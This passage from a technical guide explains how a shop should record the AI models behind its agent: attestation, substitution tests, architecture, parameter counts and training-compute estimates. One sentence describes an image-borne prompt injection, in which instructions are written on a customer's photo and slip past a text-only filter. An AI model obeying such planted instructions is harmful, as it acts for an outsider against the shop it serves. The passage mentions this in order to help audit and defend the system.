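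Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", defining reproducibility as a byte-for-byte match when someone repeats the analysis elsewhere. They tested a model that predicts cancer outcomes using many small decision trees, in a simulated research environment. Language-model agents usually choose tokens partly by chance, so two honest runs can produce different text. The replay test would therefore not work for such agents, although hashing the model's files easily would.

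### Checking a rented model

The shop can't hash the models it rents because it doesn't have their files. It could ask a model for its name, but the answer depends on the training data and the system prompt, and a distilled model may give its teacher's name.

Provider attestation would replace the missing hash with a signed statement. In a simple version, the provider sends each response with the model's exact version, the time, and hashes of the request and the answer, and signs all of this with a private key. The shop could later prove what the provider had claimed, but not that the claim was true.

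A stronger version relies on hardware. Some processors can run software in a protected area known as a trusted execution environment, hash what they load there and sign the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The provider would publish the expected hash and keep the weights secret. Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and confirm that the hash covers the weights as well as the program that loads them.

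ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites, and Staufer and colleagues found no other agent in the Index that does. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not to determine which of OpenAI's models was running.

Without attestation, the remaining option is to compare outputs statistically. This works best when a hosting company claims to serve an open-weight model, because the shop can run a genuine copy alongside it. Suppose the shop repeatedly asks both to name a tree, with the same settings. The genuine copy answers "oak" 40% of the time, and a cheaper substitute would do so 30% of the time. For a test with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of catching the substitute, the number of answers needed from each side is roughly:

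$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 350$$

That is cheap. It gets much more expensive if the host uses the substitute for only some requests, since mixing in genuine answers shrinks the difference:

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Rate of "oak" from the host | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | About 350 |
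| 50% | 35% | About 1,500 |
| 10% | 39% | About 37,000 |

These percentages are invented, but in general, detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many answers. Using many prompts and comparing whole responses can make detection more likely. So can comparing the probabilities of individual tokens, if the host's API returns them.

A positive result doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. Lower numerical precision, a hidden system prompt or a different sampling setting can also change the answers. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, testing every week gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

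A negative result can also mislead, because a dishonest host could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The shop should therefore mix the test prompts with ordinary customer messages. For a closed model, the shop has no genuine copy to compare with. It can save today's answers and repeat the test next month, which may show that the model has changed but not which model it was originally.

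An outside auditor is in an even weaker position because the agent's scaffold adds its own instructions to every prompt. It makes more sense for the shop to run these tests directly on the API and give the auditor the prompts, answers and settings.

### When to write a new record

OWASP's triggers for updating an AgBOM cover other agents as well as models, which matters here because a new sub-agent usually brings a model with it. But a provider can repoint an alias silently. The shop should check the version behind `large-latest` at least daily, and start a new record when any of these things happen:

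- The dated version behind an alias changes, or the provider stops disclosing it.
- The hash of a weight, configuration, tokenizer or adapter file changes.
- Someone adds or removes a model, including a fallback or a sub-agent's model.
- The router's version or rules change.
- The default model or the list of permitted models changes.
- The model moves to another host or to a different numerical precision.
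- A developer corrects or discloses part of the lineage.

A new system prompt needs a new entry under "scaffold" but no change to the model's entry. It is less clear how to record an unexplained result from a substitution test. The shop should keep the declared name, attach the result and ask the provider what happened.

It should also keep the old records, with the dates and times when each one started and stopped applying. If a customer complains in December about a refund the agent refused on 3 October, the December record may name a model that hadn't been released when the agent made the decision.

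## Architecture type and parameter count

Once the shop knows exactly which model each row of its list refers to, it can record that model's architecture type and parameter count. Most mistakes come from copying a word or a number without checking what it covers.

### What an architecture entry should state

Many people enter "transformer" in the architecture field, but an auditor learns very little from that label. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025) gives it as the architecture type of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives the same type for a model less than a fifth of the size. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), even defines a large language model as a "large transformer-based model" that processes text, code, images or other data.

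A useful entry covers four things:

| | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network class | Decoder-only transformer | Decoder-only transformer with a vision encoder |
| Dense or mixture-of-experts | Dense | Mixture-of-experts, 4 of 128 experts per token |
| Inputs and outputs | Text in, text out | Text and images in, text out |
| Context length | 32,768 tokens | About 256,000 tokens |

In a dense transformer, every layer has one feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small trained component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The router is part of the model and is separate from the classifier that directs the shop's messages.

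A vision encoder is a network that converts an image into numbers the language model can process. A model's input types affect its security as well as what it can do. If the shop's complaints model accepts images, a customer could write instructions to the agent on a photo of a table leg, and an abuse filter that checks only text would miss them.

Context length is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. One model can have several listed context lengths. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists 294,912 tokens at the top and "up to 256K" further down, and recommends the 4-bit version only for contexts below 64K. The shop should record the developer's maximum under architecture and its own server's limit in a separate row.

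"Reasoning model" doesn't belong in the architecture type field. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers because its developer trained it to and somebody has switched that behaviour on. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, notes that Mistral Small 4 has a reasoning effort setting with the values "none" and "high". The weights are the same either way, so the shop should put the training method with the other training details and the setting with the scaffold.

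"Hybrid" is worse because it has two meanings. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* calls its model a hybrid because the model can either follow an instruction directly or reason first. vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16* uses the word for a network that includes Mamba layers, which is a difference in architecture. An attention layer uses every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. A Mamba layer instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, which takes the same computation at any length but can lose details. Hybrid networks mix the two kinds of layer to handle long texts with less computation. An entry for a hybrid network should name both kinds.

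Diffusion language models start with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and fill in or revise many positions at once, over several passes, whereas a decoder-only model writes from left to right. Many diffusion models are also transformers, so an entry of "transformer" would hide this difference. An auditor needs to know which type a model is because tests that compare next-token probabilities, like the ones for rented models, won't work on diffusion models without changes.

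A developer can provide this information without publishing its full design. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep databases of frontier models and ask developers for the parameter count and "a high-level description of model architecture". The four rows above would meet that request.

Software can fill in part of the entry, but a file can be valid without it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing website. The tool converts the information it finds on a model's page, including configuration details, into a CycloneDX file. Every file had the fields CycloneDX requires, but the model-card fields, which include architecture, were often sparse or missing.

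### Total and active parameters

Total parameters are all the learned numbers in a model. Active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token. The two counts are nearly equal in a dense model, but they can differ by a factor of twenty in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model.

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI previewed on 6 October 2026, shows why a record needs both architecture type and parameter count. Mistral's documentation describes it as a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with a context of a million tokens but gives no parameter count. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model card lists about one trillion parameters in total and about 52 billion active. For each token, the model uses four of its 128 experts plus a shared expert that handles every token.

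The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because the server has to keep every expert ready for the next token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Large 4 therefore needs the memory of a trillion-parameter model but does roughly the arithmetic of a dense model with 52 billion parameters. An auditor who saw only the active count would underestimate the memory about twentyfold, and one who saw only the total would overestimate the arithmetic by as much. The second error would also inflate any estimate of training compute, which depends on the active count.

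| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 10% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 5% |

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the figures for GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that Mistral also hosts. GLM 5.3 Flash has nearly three times as many total parameters as Nemotron 3 Super, but only one and a half times as many active parameters.

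### Estimating the size of a dense model

An auditor can estimate a dense transformer's parameter count from two entries in its configuration file: the number of layers, $L$, and the width, $d$, which is how many numbers represent each token.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains four matrices of size $d \times d$. Three of them turn each token into a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to other tokens) and a value (what it passes on), and the fourth combines the results. That makes $4d^2$ parameters. In the classic design, the feed-forward block has one matrix that expands the representation to $4d$ numbers and another that shrinks it back to $d$, which adds $8d^2$. For the whole network:

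$$N \approx 12 \cdot L \cdot d^2$$

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, makes a good historical example because OpenAI published its dimensions, 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

$$12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 1.74 \times 10^{11}$$

Without its embedding table, GPT-3 has about 174 billion parameters, while OpenAI reports 175 billion. Most of the gap is the table, which has a row of 12,288 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 0.6 billion parameters. Including it brings the total to 174.6 billion, which rounds to OpenAI's figure.

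The formula is less accurate for newer models. Qwen3-8B's configuration file lists 36 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 7.2 billion parameters instead of 8.2 billion. Other entries in the same file account for the difference:

| Part | Simple formula | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | $4d^2$ | $2.5d^2$ |
| Feed-forward, per layer | $8d^2$ | $9d^2$ |
| Embedding tables | Left out | $2 \times 151{,}936 \times d$ |

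Qwen3-8B divides attention into 32 "heads" that work in parallel, but groups of four share the same keys and values. This makes the key and value matrices a quarter of the usual size. The feed-forward block has three matrices instead of two, each measuring 4,096 by 12,288. The vocabulary has 151,936 entries, and the model uses one embedding table to read tokens and a separate one to write them. The corrected sum is:

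$$11.5 \times 36 \times 4{,}096^2 + 2 \times 151{,}936 \times 4{,}096 \approx 6.95 \times 10^9 + 1.24 \times 10^9 = 8.19 \times 10^9$$

The changes to attention and to the feed-forward block nearly cancel out, and the embedding tables cause most of the error. The simple formula is still accurate enough to catch an entry of 80 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Counting the experts

The simple formula doesn't work for an MoE model. Vultr's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. With those values, the formula gives 37.6 billion parameters, about an eighteenth of the actual total. Nearly all the remaining parameters are in the experts.

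An auditor can estimate the size of one expert from published totals. NVIDIA gives the language model, without its vision encoder, 673 billion parameters in total and 39 billion active. The first figure counts all 128 experts in each layer and the second counts only four. Everything outside the experts, such as attention, is in both figures and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The difference of 634 billion is therefore the 124 unused experts in each of the 61 layers:

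$$\frac{634 \times 10^{9}}{124 \times 61} \approx 84\ \text{million parameters per expert}$$

All the experts together then have about 654 billion parameters, leaving 19 billion for attention, embeddings and everything else. The estimate assumes that every layer has a full set of experts. If a few layers were dense, each expert would be slightly larger. The auditor would have to check the weight files to find out whether any are.

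The same arithmetic may explain an error in vLLM's guide, which lists 22 billion active parameters for Large 3, while Mistral's figure is 41 billion. By this estimate, the four chosen experts in all 61 layers come to about 20 billion, so vLLM's figure may include little besides the experts and omit most of what every token passes through. vLLM doesn't say how it got the number.

Even the figure of 41 billion depends on what the customer sends. It includes 39 billion parameters for the language model and 2.5 billion for the vision encoder, which the model does not use for text-only messages.

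Reports on Large 4 disagree by a similar amount. Gerke, in *Large 4*, gave 49 billion active parameters at the time of the preview, while the later model card lists 52 billion. Mistral continued training in between, but further training normally changes the parameters' values, not their number. A vision encoder of about 3 billion parameters would explain the gap if only one count included it, but this is a guess. The shop should record the model card's figure with its date.

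### Common errors in the count

Some developers include embedding tables in a parameter count and others don't. The choice can change the count substantially for small models. Embeddings make up less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters, but 15% of Qwen3-8B's and nearly a third of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2's. A developer who leaves them out could honestly describe Qwen3-8B as a 7-billion-parameter model, so the shop's record lists "including embedding tables" under scope.

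The shop's adapter has 44 million parameters, about half a percent of the base model's total. A program that reads only the adapter's folder might report 44 million as the size of the whole model, so the two counts need separate rows. An adapter merged into the base weights doesn't increase the total.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. This shrinks the files and usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't remove any parameters. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the model card for a 4-bit version, lists the same 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters as the original. Automatic counts can be wrong because many 4-bit formats pack two parameters into one byte, and a program that counts each byte as one parameter will report half the true number.

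Product names are a poor guide to a model's size. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. Mistral's Large model had 675 billion in the third generation and has about a trillion in the fourth. GLM 5.3 Flash has 320 billion, although its name suggests a small model.

Numbers in a model's name are helpful if the reader knows how to interpret them. "120B A12B" in Nemotron's full name means 120 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active. Mixtral 8x7B, an early MoE model from Mistral, has about 47 billion parameters in total. People often multiply 8 by 7 and get 56 billion, but the eight experts in each layer share the rest of the network.

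### Checking the count against the file size

An auditor can roughly check a parameter count from the file size of the weights, without opening the model. The size in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits and about 35 GB at 4 bits. If a record lists 8 billion parameters at 16 bits and the weights take up 140 GB, either there is a mistake in the record or the stored weights belong to a different model.

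Quantised files are usually larger than this estimate. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports the sizes of several compressed versions of that model, including some from the company Unsloth:

| Version of Large 4 | Estimate for 1 trillion parameters | Reported size | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 4-bit | 500 GB | About 610 GB | 4.9 |
| Unsloth, 2-bit | 250 GB | 302 to 378 GB | 2.4 to 3.0 |
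| Unsloth, 1-bit | 125 GB | 233 GB | 1.9 |

The number of bits on the label applies to only some of the parameters. NVIDIA explains that the 4-bit version of Large 3 quantises only the MoE weights. That version also stores scaling factors, extra numbers that help recover the original values. Large 4 probably works in a similar way, which would account for at least part of the extra 110 GB. In Unsloth's smallest version, the average parameter takes up nearly twice the number of bits on the label.

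A download can also contain more than one copy of a model. Willison gives the size of Mistral Small 4 on Hugging Face as 242 GB. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* describes the model's weights as 8-bit, so 119 billion of them should take up about 119 GB. An auditor who estimated the parameter count from the download size would get 242 billion. The download may contain the same weights in two file layouts, and a list of the individual files would show whether it does.

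Inconsistent units cause smaller errors. ApX, a website that calculates hardware needs for models, gives 1,257 GB for Large 3 at 16 bits, but 675 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 1,350 GB. The figures agree if ApX is using binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones.

The check is therefore good at catching a wrong model or a misplaced decimal point, but it can't tell 8.2 billion parameters from 7.6 billion. For an exact count, the shop should read the matrix dimensions from the weight files. Files in the widely used safetensors format start with a header that lists the shape and precision of every matrix, so a program can add up the parameters in seconds without loading the model.

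### What an auditor can infer

Architecture and parameter count are most useful for catching contradictions. If the shop's files have 40 layers and 14 billion parameters, they aren't Qwen3-8B, even if the folder has that name. If a small company claims to run the official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 on an office computer, the auditor can be fairly sure it doesn't, because Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The company may be using a more heavily compressed version, a different model or Mistral's API, each of which would need a different entry.

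The architecture entry also lists the model's input types and context length, which determine what can reach the model. An auditor can use the input types to decide whether to test the agent with images, and the context length to check whether a long complaint, the customer's history and the system prompt will all fit. If they don't, the scaffold has to cut something, and the auditor should ask what, because the agent could lose a standing instruction about refunds.

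Two models can have the same architecture and parameter count without being the same model. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-8B's weights, for example to make it approve every refund, changes neither. Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning to Large 4 between the preview and the release. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Lautier. An auditor needs the hash or the exact version to tell such models apart. These fields also don't show what data a developer used or which requests the model refuses, and size alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

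The provider's documentation usually lists the input types and context length of the large model the shop rents. Providers of closed models often don't publish the parameter counts, in which case the shop should mark both counts as undisclosed. A guess based on the model's name or price would look like a fact to anyone who copied it later.

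## Total training compute

The shop's record lists the training compute of Qwen3-8B as 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone else could correctly enter a different number, because organizations disagree about which work counts as training. They can also estimate compute either from the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it, and the two estimates can differ by a factor of ten.

### What "total" includes

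Suppose a developer spends the following on a new model (the figures are invented):

| Work | Compute, in 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 0.6 |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | 0.5 |
| An earlier run that the developer abandoned | 0.4 |
| Training a larger model to act as the teacher | 10.0 |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute in regulation, recommends focusing on pre-training compute, which gives a total of 3.0. This fits the scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, and is more practical than measuring again after later changes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the compute the project used, except compute that went into existing open resources or into work done only to reduce risks to society. This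 includes the abandoned run and brings the total to 4.5, or 14.5 if the teacher was part of the same project.

The European Commission (2025) sets out more detailed rules in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under its definition of cumulative compute, the total is 4.1. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, has its own convention. The table compares the Commission's rules with Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that database:

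| Work | European Commission, cumulative compute | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Training of a base model that the developer built on | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Recorded in a separate column |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | No rule given |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | No rule given |
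| Training a distillation teacher | Not counted | No rule given |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | Not counted | No rule given |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not counted | No rule given |
| Experiments that only taught the developer something | Not counted | No rule given |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count an abandoned training run that people merely learnt from, but it does count the run if the developer started the final model from its weights, because the training of any weights that go into the model is included.

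The teacher is the largest item in the example, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train it. Running the teacher to produce private examples, however, seems to fall under the rule for synthetic data. Two developers could therefore train identical students and report the same compute, even if one used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and the other downloaded one for free.

The Commission uses cumulative compute to assess whether a model has "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. For other models, it counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which probably excludes the generation of synthetic data. The record should therefore give both the compute figure and the definition used.

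When the shop fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, the cumulative total is Alibaba's compute plus about 10¹⁸ FLOP for the adapter. This fine-tuning does not make the shop the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. They are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as the interpretation that will guide enforcement. It is less clear whether they have changed since. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is exactly a year after the original, so it is probably an error, and the Commission's page for the text showed no amendment on 1 May. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers'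 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its compute threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines at any time, so the shop should write "Commission rules, July 2025" next to any figure that follows them.

### Counting the operations

The rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from counting what happens to one parameter in training. In the forward pass, the network multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass works out how the model's error depends on the parameter, and also how it depends on the incoming number, so that the layer before can make its own corrections. Each of these takes another multiplication and another addition. The backward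 pass therefore costs four operations, and the two passes together cost six:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot N \cdot D$$

$N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so $D$ is about 10 trillion.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

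$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

OpenAI published a figure of 3.14 × 10²³. Using the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters removes the small gap. Because OpenAI calculated its figure with the same rule, the match confirms the inputs but not the number of operations the chips performed.

The formula also shows why an auditor can't work out training compute from parameter count alone. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and another with 600 million that took 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model needed more compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as the larger model.

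Calculating total training compute requires a token count as well as the active parameter count. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so each trillion training tokens would take about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At 32 trillion tokens, the total would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. An auditor who has only the active parameter count should record the figure per trillion tokens and leave the total blank.

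### Counting chip time

The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30–50% for typical large training runs.

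One of Epoch AI's examples is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. The chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 30%:

$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (1.25 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

OpenAI did not publish the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch AI had to assume both. This is why it prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

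One of the Commission's examples shows how misleading a utilisation assumption can be. "Model H" is a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta lists the same number of hours and up to 9 trillion training tokens. Counting operations from those tokens and the model's 1.23 billion parameters gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth as much.

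Utilisation of around 5% would reconcile the two figures. Another possible explanation is that Meta used outputs from larger Llama models to train this one, and the hours may include the time spent running them. In that case, the hardware did perform the extra operations, but 6·N·D leaves them out because it covers only the smaller model's training. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

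### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published the inputs for both methods. It is an MoE model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Using the total parameter count gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high. The Commission's guidelines make this mistake easy because they define the parameter term in the formula as the total number of parameters. That definition is correct for the dense models they apply it to, but for an MoE model Epoch AI counts only the active experts.

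DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. The H800's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic at 8 bits and the rest at higher precision, so neither peak is exactly right:

| Method | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
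| Operations, active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations, total parameters (wrong) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time, 16-bit peak, 30–50% utilisation | 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip time, 8-bit peak, 30–50% utilisation | 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first and third rows agree. The first and fourth agree only if utilisation was about 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is below Epoch AI's typical range. An auditor who knew only the chip-hours could therefore have entered anything from 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

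The wrong parameter count is much easier to detect from chip time. To perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the reported hours, each chip would have needed an average speed of 6.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about three times its 8-bit peak, which is impossible at any utilisation. An auditor can run the same test on any record that gives chip-hours.

DeepSeek also reports 119,000 chip-hours for extending the model's context length and 5,000 for post-training. At the same average speed, these hours would raise the total compute to about 3.4 × 10²⁴. The reported hours exclude earlier research and experiments, much as the Commission's rules do.

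### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In pre-training, the model performs a forward and a backward pass on every token. Reinforcement learning is less regular. The model writes many attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and the developer trains on some or all of the results. Writing takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. Updating the weights takes the usual six:

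$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 2 \cdot N \cdot D_{\text{written}} + 6 \cdot N \cdot D_{\text{trained}}$$

Suppose a dense model with 8 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts, and its developer trains it on a tenth of those tokens. Generation takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP and training takes 4.8 × 10²¹, for a total of about 2.1 × 10²². Applying 6·N·D to only the training tokens would give less than a quarter of that total, while applying it to all the generated tokens would give more than twice the total. Developers would have to publish both token counts to prevent these errors. The formula also leaves out the compute used by any model that scores the attempts.

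The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning resemble private synthetic data, so the rule about discarded samples should cover them. The annex excludes the compute used to train a reward model but isn't explicit about the compute used to run one.

The hardware method counts every operation in principle, but its usual assumption about utilisation is unreliable here. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, which tends to leave chips waiting for memory. Attempts also differ in length, so some chips may sit idle until the longest attempt finishes. If the model is learning to use tools, the chips may also wait for the tools to respond.

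DeepSeek later reported about 147,000 H800 chip-hours for R1, a reasoning model trained from DeepSeek-V3's base model, mainly by reinforcement learning. That is 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 35% of their peak 16-bit throughput, and 5 × 10²² FLOP if they ran at 10%. Both figures are less than 6% of V3's compute, so the choice between them barely affects R1's cumulative total. Leaving out the base model would be a far larger error, because the entry would then include only a small fraction of the compute used to produce R1.

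Pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators were drafting the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training have since become more important. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the same uncertainty over utilisation could more than double the estimated total. A figure calculated from pre-training tokens would also omit Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4, so it would be identical for the preview and the release.

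Generating synthetic data can add substantially to the training compute of even a small model. Suppose Alibaba had used a 72-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion of Qwen3-8B's training tokens. That would have taken 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, adding more than 40% to the shop's estimate. Alibaba might also have used the same tokens to train several other models. The Commission doesn't explain how to divide the compute among them, so a cautious provider would count all of it for each model.

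### Smaller errors in the formula

The factor of six leaves out part of the attention mechanism. Comparing each token with the earlier ones takes arithmetic that involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. In the classic transformer design, with width $d$ and training texts of $n$ tokens, the missing share relative to the rest is:

$$\frac{n}{12 \cdot d}$$

The error is 1.4% for GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288 and was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. For a model with Qwen3-8B's width of 4,096, it is about 8% on texts of 4,096 tokens and 67% on texts of 32,768. The error is small if a developer uses long texts only in a short final stage, and serious if most of the training uses them.

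The Commission limits the formula to "large" models, which should exclude such cases, but its definition of "large" doesn't work as written. The number of parameters must be significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. A model with 600 million parameters would meet that condition at any context length well below 7 billion tokens, so in practice the condition excludes nothing. The Commission probably meant the model's width, not its number of parameters. Width is the quantity in the formula above and in the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites.

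Embedding tables cause a smaller discrepancy. Looking up a token's row in the input table takes no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts it as zero. Using the output table does require arithmetic. Qwen3-8B has 8.19 billion parameters with both tables, 7.57 billion with the output table alone and 6.95 billion with neither. With 36 trillion tokens, these counts give 1.77, 1.64 and 1.50 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

LoRA fine-tuning takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. The shop froze the base model's weights, so the backward pass passed the error back through the layers without calculating corrections for those weights. For the shop's 20 million tokens, that comes to about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The record's "about 10¹⁸" is a little high but has the right order of magnitude.

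Figures copied from other sources may count operations differently. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI counts them as two and converts such figures to match. Neither Epoch AI nor the Commission adjusts for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

### How wide the error is

The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. That margin is reasonable for a provider, which has its own logs. It would be a mistake for an outsider to copy it into a record, because it describes the accuracy expected of the provider's estimate, not the outsider's.

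Epoch AI attaches much wider ranges to the entries in its database, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the value, or everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Some important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The inputs are mostly credible guesses |

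A "confident" estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers a range from about 6 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated "likely" because its developers reported one week of training on one V100 chip but did not report the number format, which could change the result by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because Epoch AI worked from second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

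Each label covers an entry's parameter count, dataset size and compute, and reflects the least certain of the three. An auditor with good inputs can therefore sometimes justify a narrower range. For DeepSeek-V3, a factor of three around 3.3 × 10²⁴ allows values up to 10²⁵, but the upper end is unlikely given the chip-hours, because the chips would have had to sustain more than half of their peak 8-bit throughput for the whole run.

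When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models with known compute and scores, then reads off the compute that would match the unknown model's score. To reduce one source of error, it compared leading language models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. These estimates need their own label in a record because they are derived from the model's capabilities, so an auditor who used them as evidence of those capabilities would be reasoning in a circle.

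### Writing the entry

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* calls for itemised reports, and McKernon and colleagues would have a government registry ask for compute used in training, retraining and post-training. Separate rows also suit the shop, because it can estimate some parts of Qwen3-8B's total but not others:

| Part | Value in FLOP | Range | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
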